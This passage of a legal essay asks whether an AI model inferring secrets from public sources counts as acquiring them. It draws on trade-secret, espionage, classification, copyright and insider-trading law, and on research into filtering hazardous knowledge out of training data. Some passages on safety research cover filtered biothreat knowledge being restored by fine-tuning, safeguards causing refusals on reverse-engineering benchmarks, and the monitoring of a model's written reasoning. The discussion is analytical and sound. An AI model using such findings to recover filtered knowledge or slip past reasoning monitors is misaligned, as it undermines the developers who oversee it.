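National could not escape liability by showing that it might have developed the process without the manual, because it had in fact used the manual. But Congress excluded actual independent derivation from the "improper means" of getting a trade secret, along with reverse engineering (studying a finished product to learn how it works). *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* says that a person who independently develops another's secret functionally becomes its co-owner. Someone who reverse engineers a secret may even acquire a trade secret of their own if the work was "lengthy and expensive". *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent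 Problem* (2026) quotes this condition from the official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law for the American states.

Two firms that have never dealt with each other can hold the same secret without either having taken it from the other. If one publishes it, it is no longer a secret for either.

### Improper means

On March 19, 1969, two photographers in Beaumont, Texas, Rolfe and Gary Christopher, flew over a DuPont plant and took sixteen pictures for a client they refused to name. DuPont planned to make methanol there by a secret process, and parts of the equipment were visible from above because the plant had no roof yet. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) reproduces Judge Goldberg's opinion in *E. I. du Pont deNemours & Co. v. Christopher* (1970).

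The Christophers argued that they had stayed in public airspace, broken no aviation rule and betrayed no confidence. Goldberg thought none of this mattered. A competitor may discover a process by its own research or by analysing the finished product, but may not take it from an owner who is making reasonable efforts to keep it secret. He thought it unreasonable to make DuPont roof over a building site, at enormous expense, to stop what he called "a school boy's trick". The court was deciding only whether DuPont had a valid claim, so nobody had yet proved the facts.

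DuPont alleged that a skilled person could deduce the process from the photographs, so the client would still have had to infer it. As with Huang's card data, the client's own analysis did not excuse the way somebody had obtained the photographs.

Goldberg's rule is hard to reconcile with the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which also excludes "any other lawful means of acquisition" from improper means. A flight that broke no law seems to fit that exclusion. Yet courts still follow his rule and have extended his reasoning to software.

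Compulife sells software that compares life-insurance prices. It encrypts its database of insurers' rates, some of which are not public, but anyone can request unlimited quotes on its website. Competitors used a program to request quotes automatically (scraping) and collected between 3 million and 43.5 million of them. In *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman* (Brasher, 2024), the Eleventh Circuit upheld a judgment that the competitors had misappropriated a trade secret. The collection could be secret even if individual quotes were public. The competitors had to pay about $184,000 in compensation and twice that in punitive damages.

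Brasher accepted that scraping can be legitimate, but these defendants had copied the order of Compulife's code so that their requests would work, and he compared this deception to the Christophers' flight. Mondaq's *Webscraping a Publicly Available Database May Constitute Trade Secret Misappropriation* (2020) concluded more broadly from an earlier appeal in the same case that looking up quotes by hand would hardly ever be improper, but using a bot to collect more than anyone feasibly could by hand might well be.

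The broader version is awkward because it is not obvious why the law should treat many clerks more favorably than a program. A clerk who requested one quote every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need about four years to collect 3 million quotes and about 60 years to collect 43.5 million, but sixty clerks could collect the larger number in about a year.

Ordinary people seem to share some of the court's suspicion. According to a Rutgers summary, *The AI Penalty in Trade Secret Law*, by Camilla Hrdy, Joseph Avery and Mike Schuster, reports a survey in which participants read about a competitor extracting trade secrets from a company's website. Most participants held the competitor liable in both versions of the story, 73.3% when it used AI and 60.3% when a team of workers did the same thing by hand. One explanation is that courts tell jurors to consider whether the owner could have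 foreseen and prevented the method, and AI still seems unusual. If so, the gap should shrink as AI agents become familiar. The survey is weak evidence about a model that reads unrelated public pages, because the competitor in the story took the secrets from the owner's own site.

### When a secret becomes easy to find

Someone who works out a trade secret independently is not liable for doing so, and the information remains a trade secret. But information that is "readily ascertainable" by proper means is not a trade secret, so even someone who copied it from the owner's files has not stolen one, although they may have broken a contract or committed burglary. Graves (2025) complains that courts confuse the two ideas. The difference is largely in how much effort it takes to work out the information. According to IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret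 Protection* (2026), information is generally readily ascertainable if it is available in public sources such as patents, trade journals and reference books.

AI can turn the first situation into the second. Suppose a model could have worked out from the literature, in an afternoon, how to build and run ICI's reactor. National would still have learned the design from the manual, and the argument that it could have developed the process independently would still fail. But National could now argue that it could have done so easily, which would mean that ICI had no trade secret to protect. Copying that would have been unlawful in 1965 might therefore be lawful today, even though National had done no more work.

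In April 2026, IPWatchdog knew of no reported decision on this point but expected courts to treat discovery by AI like discovery in any other public source. Some commentators fear that most trade secrets would then disappear. IPWatchdog also mentions a more optimistic view, that information AI can easily find in public sources doesn't deserve protection. That view is convincing for information that was always public, but less so for ICI, which had paid for the trial and error before any model could make it unnecessary.

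Mandel, Choksi and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do*, argue that the law tolerated reverse engineering partly because it was slow and needed experts, which gave inventors a head start. They cite SRE-Bench, a test in which models use standard tools to take apart compiled programs they have never seen. GPT-5.5 fully solved 4% of the tasks. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 56.9%, at about $13.50 per program, although its safeguards made it refuse some tasks. Without safeguards, it solved 88% on the first attempt. Taking a program apart is a different skill from combining public facts, but these results show how quickly a cost barrier can fall.

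Hrdy (2025) writes in *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* that someone who uses ChatGPT to find another's trade secret could "potentially" be liable. Liability depends on whether the information is still a trade secret now that AI can discover it, and on whether the method counts as improper.

The first of these will be hard to prove fairly. A defendant who already knows the answer can lead a model to it with a few questions, then tell the court that any model could have found it. A fair test would give the model only what an outsider knew at the time, without hinting at which features mattered. The employee who gave Claude the elliptic-curve problem avoided one such hint by not mentioning the joke. Owners can also abuse hindsight. Graves describes "gerrymandered" claims, in which an owner defines its secret combination to highlight what it shares with the defendant's product and leaves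 out the differences.

Trade-secret law applies to the submarine only by analogy, because the navy's schedule is not business information. By that analogy, the person who asked has derived the date independently and may keep it. The satellite images are the most doubtful input, since a submarine at its pier is as exposed from above as DuPont's pipes were. But Goldberg was protecting owners from spying they could not reasonably have anticipated or prevented, and any navy now expects satellites overhead. An agent that extracted a tug company's entire booking database through millions of small queries would be harder to defend, but the complaint would come from the tug company rather than the navy.

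### Gorin and Heine

The US espionage statutes cover "information relating to the national defense", a broader and vaguer category than classified information. The Supreme Court interpreted the phrase in *Gorin v. United States* (1941). Gorin, a Soviet agent, had bought the contents of more than fifty reports from a civilian investigator for naval intelligence in California. Most of the reports were about Japanese activities in the United States. Justice Reed read "national defense" broadly, to include the armed forces and related preparations for war, and held that the foreign country receiving the information need not be an enemy.

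The defendants objected that such a broad law was too vague to obey. Reed answered that it punished only people who acted in bad faith, meaning they intended the information to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or had reason to believe it would. He thought such an intent was very unlikely when there was no reason for secrecy, as with reports the military had published.

Whereas Gorin had bought his information from the navy's files, Edmund Heine, a German-born American who had managed car plants for Ford, collected his from magazines. In 1940 Volkswagen asked him to report on the American aviation industry. According to Humanities' *Nazi Spies in America!* (2024), he read trade journals, talked to attendants at the World's Fair in New York and bought photographs of 50 planes for five dollars. He also wrote to the manufacturer Consolidated Aircraft, asking it to settle a bet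 about whether a plane in its advertisement was the B-24, and a public-relations assistant replied that it was. Heine condensed what he learned into reports and posted them to addresses in Peru and New York, one of which belonged to a courier for a Nazi spy ring. A jury convicted him five days after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

In November 1945 the Second Circuit reversed Heine's espionage conviction. Hand (1945), in *United States v. Heine*, noted that the statute made no distinction between friendly and hostile countries. If it covered everything useful in a war, sending a railway map to a Frenchman could be a crime, and Hand concluded that Congress could not have meant that. *Gorin* had already implied that people may pass on what the armed services publish. Hand saw no sensible difference between that and information the services had never thought it necessary to withhold, such as what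 visitors could see in an aircraft factory the army left open to everybody. He also reasoned that if Heine could lawfully publish the facts at home, he could lawfully send them abroad.

Heine had also sifted and arranged the facts. Hand held that this made no difference, because the statute was aimed at the substance of the information and "not at the act of making it more readily available for use". He also considered it irrelevant that Heine had misled the people he wrote to. But he upheld Heine's other conviction, for conspiring to act as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, writing that only a simpleton could fail to see whom Heine was working for.

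*Heine* clearly protects aggregation. It would cover the folder of tug positions, advertisements and images, even if somebody sent it to a foreign navy, though that person might have to register as a foreign agent. Whether it covers the sailing date is less clear, because Hand's argument rested on the services' apparent consent, and the navy has classified its schedule but made no effort to hide the tugs. A later case, *United States v. Dedeyan* (1978), leaves the same doubt. The jury instructions, which Quist quotes, put information outside the statute if its sources are lawfully available to the public and the government has "made no effort to guard such information". A defendant would argue that "such information" means the tug signals, and a prosecutor that it means the date.

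The defendant has the better argument in peacetime. Hand worried about criminal liability for passing on things anyone may see, and readers cannot avoid drawing conclusions from what they see. A curious person who asks a model about a submarine would also lack the bad faith that *Gorin* requires. Someone asking on behalf of a hostile navy would have the required intent, and the prosecution would then depend on what "such information" means.

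The law is much stricter in wartime. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), a leading case on press freedom, the Supreme Court said that a government at war might prevent the publication of "the sailing dates of transports", meaning troopships. This was a passing remark in a case about a Minneapolis newspaper, but its example is close to the submarine case, and the Court didn't say how the publisher had learned the dates. The current espionage statute also makes it a separate offence in wartime to collect or publish information about the movement of warships with intent that the enemy receive it. The maximum penalty is death, and the text has no exception for public sources.

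### Whose information it is

The model's answer might be classified even if the person who asked has committed no crime, but *Executive Order 13526* rules this out in most cases because classified information must be owned, produced or controlled by the government. "Control" means the originating agency's authority to regulate access, so the navy cannot gain control of a stranger's chat log by declaring its contents dangerous.

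Under this requirement, whether an answer can be classified depends on who asked for it. Suppose a naval officer and a student ask the same commercial model the same question and both receive "the 14th". If the navy commissioned the officer's question as part of a security review, the model produced the answer for the government, and an official could classify it. The student's answer is outside the classification system. Both answers match the date on the schedule in the navy's safe, and that schedule remains classified whatever the student does. The order provides that information doesn't automatically lose its classification when somebody discloses identical or similar information without authority, so a correct guess presumably doesn't automatically declassify it either.

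This makes some sense because classification is mainly a set of instructions to people who work for the government or have signed an agreement with it, about how to store papers and whom to show them to. The student has made no such agreement, so the government needs a statute that binds everybody if it wants to stop the student from publishing.

### Nuclear information

The Atomic Energy Act's category of Restricted Data extends to private work, but Quist thought classifying information from that work would generally be futile if the government could not control its spread.

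Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, wrote an article about the principles of the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. He had read public material, visited weapons plants and interviewed people who worked in the field. The magazine sent a draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, and in 1979 the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to forbid publication.

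The government argued that some of the article's content had never been public, and that even if every piece had been, presenting certain concepts together for the first time was dangerous. This is the mosaic argument, used against a private author. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide but feared that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to a nuclear war. There is a strong constitutional rule against stopping publication in advance, but *Near v. Minnesota* made an exception for news of troop movements in wartime, and Warren compared the article to such news.

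No higher court reviewed that reasoning. While the appeal was pending, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same material. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that autumn. A trial judge had been willing to enforce the category against private work for about six months, but the case doesn't establish that the Constitution permits this. It also supports Quist's remark about futility, since a second outsider had reached similar conclusions.

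The government already had reason to expect this from the Nth Country Experiment, which the laboratory at Livermore, California, ran from 1964 to 1967. The laboratory asked a few young physicists, who had doctorates but no experience of weapons work, to try to produce a credible nuclear bomb design from unclassified sources. Their more experienced colleagues judged that they had succeeded. The laboratory classified the result, so the physicists could not show their design to anybody without a clearance, even though they had read only open literature.

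The physicists had some help beyond public information, although their work is often taken as proof that such information was enough. They could propose experiments, and weapons specialists told them what the results would probably have been, which is feedback an outsider would not have had. The case is also an imperfect example of private work becoming secret, because the laboratory was paying the physicists and officials could have classified their report under the ordinary rule for information produced for the government.

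A sailing date is not Restricted Data, even if the submarine has a nuclear reactor. If Congress extended the same approach to naval movements, the model's answer would become secret as soon as the model wrote it. The student would not automatically be a criminal, since the main offence under the Act is passing the data on with intent to harm the United States or help another country, or with reason to believe it will be used that way. But the student could no longer freely repeat a conclusion drawn from tug signals, and neither could anyone else who had watched the harbour. Congress has accepted something like this for nuclear weapons because the possible harm is so large and the subject so narrow, whereas ship movements are visible to whole towns.

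### Norway, Germany and China

Other countries have gone further than the United States in treating conclusions drawn from open sources as state secrets. The Norwegian example is the closest to the submarine case. In 1979 Nils Petter Gleditsch, of the peace research institute in Oslo, and Owen Wilkes, a New Zealander working with him, wrote a report on the stations in Norway that gathered intelligence on the Soviet Union. They used telephone directories and other open publications, and looked at antennas from outside the fences. An Oslo court convicted them in 1981, and Norway's Supreme Court upheld the convictions the following year. Both received suspended sentences and fines. The courts accepted that a person can create a secret by systematically combining open information, even if each part is lawful to know.

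On that reasoning, someone who works out the sailing date and publishes it could be guilty in Norway, depending on their intent and how much the date revealed. A foreign service that had already done the work might have valued a second, independent report that agreed with its own, and a smaller or poorer adversary might not have done the work at all. These points only partly answer the objection that the Soviet Union could read a telephone directory as well as the two peace researchers could. The point about smaller or poorer adversaries is weaker with AI, because the work then costs almost nothing.

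German courts developed a similar doctrine in treason law, the *Mosaiktheorie*. Facts that were public separately could form a state secret once somebody had assembled them into a new picture. The doctrine's best-known test began in October 1962, when the news magazine *Der Spiegel* published an article on the weakness of West Germany's defences. The police arrested its publisher, Rudolf Augstein, and several of its journalists on suspicion of treason. The magazine could show that much of the material had appeared elsewhere, but under the mosaic doctrine this did not fully answer the charge. In 1965 the Federal Court of Justice refused to put Augstein and the article's main author, Conrad Ahlers, on trial.

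Parliament rewrote the law in 1968. A state secret must now be accessible only to a limited group of people, and its secrecy must be necessary to avert the danger of serious harm to the country's external security. German lawyers still disagree about how much of the mosaic doctrine survives this change. The definition covers "findings" as well as facts and objects, which would fit an inferred sailing date. But the person who asked for the date can point to the word "accessible". If anybody with an ordinary chatbot can get the date, it is hard to argue that only a limited group has access to it. This is the same argument as the one about readily ascertainable trade secrets, and it too works only if the model reliably gives the right answer. If the model gives the right date only one time in five, the date is not accessible in any useful sense.

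China's revised Law on Guarding State Secrets, in force since May 2024, expressly requires the secrecy authorities to guard against leaks that result from aggregating and linking data. It also requires state bodies and other organisations to strengthen their protection of data that become state secrets once combined. Like the American rule on compilations, the clause mainly covers how organisations protect their own holdings, and it does not specify what happens to an outsider who combines public data. But since 2023 China's definition of espionage has extended beyond state secrets to other documents and data "related to national security and interests", if they are obtained illegally for a foreign organisation. A foreign analyst who asked a model when a Chinese submarine would sail could not safely rely on the tug signals having been public, because Chinese officials would also have a large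 say in whether collecting them had been legal.

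## What it means for a model to possess information

Gorin bought reports from a naval investigator and Huang downloaded his bank's card records, so it was easy to say what information each had. It is harder to say what information a language model has. Training sets billions of numbers, called weights, that determine the model's answers, and nobody can simply point to the ones that hold a particular fact. "The model has the navy's schedule" could mean any of five things.

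| State | In the submarine case | What the navy could still do |
|---|---|---|
| In reach | The tug signals, advertisements and images are online | Ask the tug firms to delay their signals |
| Derivable | A model could work out the 14th at some cost | Plant false clues |
| Encoded | The model's weights yield the 14th without any searching | Persuade the developer to withdraw or retrain the model |
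| Stated | The model has written "the 14th" in a chat or a report | Get the record deleted |
| Known | A person has the date and has reason to trust it | Change the date |

A secret does not have to pass through these states in order. A model with a search tool can state the date even if its weights encode nothing about submarines. Another model may have the date encoded in its weights but never state it because nobody asks. Distinguishing the states matters in practice because the navy's remedy is different in each.

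### Locked files, lucky guesses and unread reports

Suppose the navy posts its encrypted schedule online, and somebody sets up a public machine that tries a trillion keys a second. A 56-bit key, as in a US standard from the 1970s, has about 72 quadrillion possible values, and the machine needs at most 20 hours to find the right one. With a 128-bit key, the machine could need about ten billion billion years. The encrypted schedule is in reach either way, but it is derivable only with the short key.

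Even 20 hours may be too long. If the submarine sails in ten hours, the machine has only an even chance of finding the short key in time. A claim that a secret can be derived therefore means little unless it includes a budget and a deadline.

Before switching on the machine, its owner does not seem to possess the schedule, but could get it for the cost of a day's electricity. If that counted as possession, anyone with an internet connection and a good model would possess thousands of secrets they had never thought about. Being able to get the schedule so cheaply may still be reason enough to regulate the machine.

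A model might also list 51 possible sailing dates, of which only the 14th is right. The list includes the correct date but doesn't show which one it is. Even if the list were certain to include the right day, a reader who began with 365 equally likely days would only raise the chance of the 14th from 0.3% to 2%. The list would be of little use except to an enemy who could watch the harbour on all 51 mornings.

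An easy way to check the guesses changes this, as it did with the elliptic-curve seeds. The key-testing machine can reject a wrong key because a wrong key turns the file into gibberish. With such a check, getting one answer right out of 51 is nearly as good as getting all 51 right.

Correct and incorrect guesses have a common origin, according to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026). Discoveries are by definition missing from the training data, as are countless falsehoods. Across two model families, the paper found that models made more discoveries when a larger share of the facts in their training data appeared only once, a measure called the "monofact rate". Earlier theoretical work had linked the same rate to hallucination. A developer who stopped a model from ever going beyond its sources would presumably lose the correct inferences along with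 the false ones.

An agent might predict that a ship will sail on the 14th and write the date on page 312 of a report that nobody opens. The firm possesses the report in the way people possess unopened letters, but nobody at the firm knows the date. To know it, an employee would have to read page 312 and have a reason to believe it, such as the agent having named the right day for nine of the last ten sailings. Rules about storage should still cover the report, because a thief could copy it. A rule against acting on secrets usually doesn't apply until somebody reads the date, but it could apply sooner if another program reads the date and acts on it.

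### Hints scattered through training data

Researchers cannot yet reliably read a fact off a model's weights, so they usually have to use the model's answers to infer what it encodes. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, showed that a model can encode a conclusion that no document in its training data states. They worried that a model could still infer a dangerous fact if developers deleted it from the training data but left hints about it in many separate documents.

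In their main experiment, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 further training, called fine-tuning, on the distances and directions between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". In one example, the distance from Sydney to City 50337 was 16,900 km, which places it somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A distance from a second city narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third normally shows which point is right. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so the model could not just learn that the place was close to Brussels. They supplied about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities.

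The researchers then asked ten fine-tuned models what City 50337 was, without putting any distances in the prompt or letting the models reason in writing. The models answered correctly 56% of the time. They also gave an average probability of 57% to the correct local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries, even though they first had to infer which country the city was in.

Another task used coin flips, one per training example. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, with 90% confidence, takes at least 122 flips. The researchers could use the probabilities a GPT-3.5 model gave to tell which coin it had trained on in 22 of 24 cases. Models could also write simple arithmetic functions, such as adding 14, after training only on individual input-output pairs, but they struggled with more complicated functions. GPT-4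 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models.

Treutlein and colleagues have some evidence that the models had encoded "Paris", rather than merely memorising the distances and deriving the city from them when asked. When the researchers put up to 200 training examples into the prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed the city task, and going from 10 examples to 200 hardly helped. If it could not do the geometry with the distances in the prompt, it probably didn't do it from memory either. The comparison isn't conclusive, because 200 examples are far fewer than the thousands it had trained on.

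Treutlein and colleagues doubted that 2024 models could do the same with dangerous information. The training sets in their experiments contained only hints, whereas ordinary training data mixes any hints with many irrelevant documents.

Later experiments showed the effect outside geography and arithmetic. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work in which models fine-tuned to make consistently risky choices could report that they were risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts another case, in which a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to behave as if it lived in the 19th century. A developer therefore cannot find out everything a model encodes by reading its training documents one at a time.

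But models are often surprisingly bad at combining facts silently. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this with seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three say that someone else was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last asks for a birth year that can only be worked out by combining both kinds of statement. Guessing gives the right answer a third of the time. Even with 8 billion parameters (weights) and a trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text, no model reliably did better. The largest showed a slight advantage, but adding 500 tokens of unrelated text mostly removed it.

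This does not contradict the food result, since the models and training were different, and larger models may do better. It also applies only when the model must answer immediately. A model that writes out its reasoning can take one step at a time, and predicting a sailing date takes many steps. For now, a model will probably have to write out much of such an inference to make it, and anyone monitoring its reasoning can read those steps.

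### Models trained without the secret

Developers can test what a model still encodes about a subject after they remove it from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on general web text from which they had filtered material related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. They measured the models' knowledge with harmless stand-in questions.

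The filtered models did no better than chance when the questions did not show the possible answers side by side. Filtering did not reduce their general abilities. The models still lacked most of the relevant scientific knowledge after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about it. Earlier safeguards, which were added after training, had seldom lasted more than a few hundred steps.

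These results are mildly reassuring about scattered hints, because the filtered web text must have contained indirect evidence about the missing subject, yet the models did not piece the answers together from it during training. However, the filter was deliberately broad and removed many of the hints too. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that models can learn from short passages inside otherwise harmless documents. A filter that works on whole documents can catch these passages only by discarding a lot of useful text.

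O'Brien and colleagues also gave the models an open-book test of 1,000 questions, each with a scientific abstract that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. A model can thus state a fact that its weights do not encode if a search tool supplies the source. The researchers note that a person could use the same search tool, so the model may add little when the source gives the answer outright. It could add much more when the answer must be assembled from many sources.

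Further training can also restore the missing knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how much training this takes, using medicine as a harmless substitute. When they both filtered out medical text and actively suppressed medical knowledge during training, their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. For protein models, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning could reverse filtering relatively easily.

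Some researchers train models only on text from before a certain date. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model on historical text with a cutoff of 1913 and use a list of 2,344 events to check that it keeps to the cutoff. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern model to forget what happened later does not work reliably. If a model trained only on old texts reaches a later result, it must have derived it.

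*Introducing talkie* describes a small success of this kind. The team trained a model on text from before 1931, then gave it a few solved examples and new problems in Python, a programming language that appeared decades later. One problem included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. The team counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. That is reasonable for programs, because a computer can check them, but it would be a poor way to score predictions of sailing dates.

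### Whether the weights contain it

The legal tests for when a model contains information come mostly from data-protection and copyright law. Neither was designed for secrets, but both have had to address information that isn't stored in a separate file.

The European Data Protection Board brings together the EU's privacy regulators. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says regulators may treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else.

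This test mainly concerns the encoded state, which it measures by how hard the data is to extract. By that measure, the schedule with the 128-bit key is safe to publish and the one with the 56-bit key is not. The answer can also change over time. If someone invents a better extraction method, a model that was anonymous last year may no longer be, even though its weights are the same.

How a developer got the data sometimes matters little. If a developer unlawfully trains a model on personal data but then makes the model truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the original violation should not affect the model's later operation, provided that operation involves no personal data. In Huang's case, by contrast, how he obtained the card data decided the outcome.

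Two courts appeared to disagree in November 2025 about whether weights can contain a copy of a work. GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics. The Munich court ruled that a model reproduces lyrics both when it memorises them and when it delivers them to a user, Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, prompts as simple as a question about a song's refrain had produced the lyrics. GEMA did not have to identify where in the model the lyrics were. The court found them "reproducibly fixed" in the models, as quoted in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), and did not need to decide how memorisation works.

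In London, the High Court rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images that Stability AI's image generator was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that the court found only learned patterns and features in the weights, not copyrighted works, and describes this ruling and the German one as directly contradictory. They conflict less if each court was right about the model it considered. Reproducing lyrics word for word is good evidence that a model contains a copy of them, but a model that has learned only what photographs generally look like need not contain any particular photograph.

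OpenAI decided to appeal the German copyright ruling, and MLex expected memorisation to be the main issue (*OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*). Getty was due to take its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons (*Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*).

The Munich court used the model's output as evidence of what it encoded. This works for lyrics, which are long and complicated enough to rule out coincidence, but it works badly for a short secret. A model that picks a day of the month at random will output "the 14th" about one time in thirty, and even a model that gives the right date every time might be inferring it each time from the clues. To show that the date is encoded, someone would have to cut off the model's access to the clues, ask about many sailings, and compare its answers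 with those of a similar model that was never trained on the suspect documents.

A court can avoid this problem by considering only what a model has stated. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that in November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright. A claim about a response does not depend on whether the model's weights contain the copied article, because the model could have copied it from a web page a moment earlier.

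### When an agency has "collected" data

Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, governs how US intelligence agencies gather and keep information, especially about Americans. Under the rules that implement it, information generally counts as collected once an agency receives it, and limits on keeping, searching and sharing it then apply. A commercial language model is trained on enormous amounts of Americans' data. If buying the model counted as collecting that data, an agency could hardly use the model lawfully.

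Feldman's *The Collection Fallacy* examines the interim answer that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave in November 2024 to the question of whether an agency that buys a model has collected its training data. Under that answer, it depends mainly on whether the agency can access the data "in its original form", including by reverse engineering, and whether it has the authority and intent to do so. The test covers whether the agency can recover the original records, but not what it can infer with the model. An agency could use the model to infer somebody's religion from public posts without having collected the training data, because there doesn't have to be an original record of that person's religion.

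The rules are stricter if an agency fine-tunes a model on its own protected data. The agency must then follow the full rules for that data, and even an ordinary prompt may count as a search of it. In effect, the guidance assumes that the model encodes all the data, whether or not anyone could extract it. Feldman argues that this cannot work because nobody can reliably remove one document's influence from a model without retraining it. The Defense Department may generally keep unevaluated information about Americans for at most five years, so an agency might have to discard a whole model because of one expired document.

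Feldman would apply the rules to the stated state, meaning what the user sees. That would solve the deletion problem, and it could cover the inference about religion as soon as it appeared on a screen. But his argument assumes that models learn patterns and do not store records, and the Munich lyrics show that this is only partly true. He accepts that models sometimes memorise text, and expects filters, testing and random noise added during training to keep the risk low. However, an output filter would not help if a foreign service stole the weights and ran the model without it.

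### Facts that only software has processed

An autonomous trading system might find a leaked memo about a takeover and buy shares before anyone at the fund has seen it. Under the American "knowing possession" standard, a prosecutor would have to find a person who knew about the takeover. Poelzig and Dittrich argue that EU law has no such requirement.

They start from the wording of the Market Abuse Regulation, which bans insider trading by a person who "possesses" inside information. Another paragraph of the same article covers people who know or ought to know that information is inside information. They conclude that possession doesn't strictly require human knowledge. But the system must have taken the memo in and made it part of the decision to trade; merely being able to find it isn't enough. The law then attributes both the knowledge and the trade to whoever uses the system in their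 organisation.

None of the five states matches this test exactly. The test requires more than access to the memo, but nobody has to know what the memo says. The closest state is "stated", because the information has entered a particular computation, though the system need not have written anything about it. It is less clear how the test applies to a model that trained on the memo months earlier and reads nothing confidential on the night of the trade. The memo might still have influenced the decision through the weights, but proving that would be as hard as proving that the weights encode a sailing date.

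EU law presumes that someone who possessed inside information when trading used it. A firm would also find it hard to rebut that presumption, because nobody can easily retrace how a large neural network reached its decision. Poelzig and Dittrich therefore propose a defence for firms that have taken reasonable technical precautions to keep inside information out of their systems, such as blocking access to sensitive files on internal servers. They base it on an existing defence for companies whose employees trade on inside information despite proper safeguards. If courts accept the comparison, the outcome for the fund will depend more on the precautions it had taken to keep the memo out than on what its system processed that night.

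## The case for treating AI inference as acquisition, premise by premise

The leaked takeover memo was confidential before any software read it. In the submarine and retailer cases every input was public, so a legislature that wanted to restrict the answer would have to treat the inference itself as a way of acquiring the secret. Someone who favoured such a rule could argue for it in five steps:

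1. The harm a secret does when it gets out depends on what the secret is, not on how anyone reached it.
2. The effort of assembling public facts used to protect many secrets, and AI removes most of that effort.
3. A rule that treated inference as acquisition would reduce the harm.
4. People could tell when the rule applied to them.
5. The cost to journalism, research, markets and free speech would be bearable.

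The argument needs all five premises, and they do not hold equally well for a navy and for a chain of shops.

### Does the method change the harm?

A submarine that meets an enemy outside the harbour is in the same danger whether the enemy stole the sailing date or calculated it. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* makes a similar argument about citizens' privacy, saying that the outcome of government data purchases should concern people "regardless of how the information is acquired". US agencies buy records of Americans' movements and browsing from data brokers, and the government doesn't count this as surveillance because it compels nobody to hand anything over. In one such purchase, US Special Operations Command obtained location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads.

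The Pentagon has taken both sides of this question. When it removed its weapons-testing reports, it worried about what adversaries could learn by combining unclassified facts, but it defends its own data purchases by pointing to how it got the data.

Insider-trading law is the main counterexample. It punishes a breach of duty, so Lewis Sanders could lawfully use an earnings estimate that came within a cent of the figure Bausch & Lomb's chairman was keeping from him. An investor who sells a $54 share for $50 loses $4 whether the buyer had a tip or a better model. But she chose to trade in a market where other people may be cleverer than she is, not one where the finance chief has tipped them off. That cheating is a large part of what the law tries to prevent. Sailors have made no such choice, so the premise is much stronger for the submarine than for the retailer.

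The premise needs a qualification even for the submarine, because a stolen schedule is more reliable than an inference, and a spy who has stolen one schedule can often steal the next. An enemy who is only 45% sure of the 14th might send one patrol boat, where the stolen schedule would have justified sending a squadron.

### Practical obscurity

In the late 1970s, a journalist and a press-freedom group asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts with the help of a corrupt congressman. The FBI held such records, or rap sheets, on more than 24 million people. Most of the arrests and convictions in them were public at a courthouse or police station. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), the Supreme Court still let the FBI refuse the request. It saw "a vast difference" between scattered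 records that a diligent search might find and a computerised summary in one place.

The Court used the term "practical obscurity" for the protection that scattered records have because, although anyone may look at them, finding them is so tedious that hardly anyone does. The ruling allowed the FBI to keep its own summary private but did not stop the journalist from visiting every courthouse in Pennsylvania, so it offers little support for a rule restricting the person who does the searching.

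AI has reduced the work of searching. According to Just Security, older intelligence software mostly linked records that shared an identifier, such as a name or telephone number, and analysts had to sort the material into categories first. A language model can read unsorted reports, transcripts and posts, and recognise a writer from style and content without any shared identifier. Anthropic's chief executive has warned that AI could assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale.

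### From Jones to Chatrie

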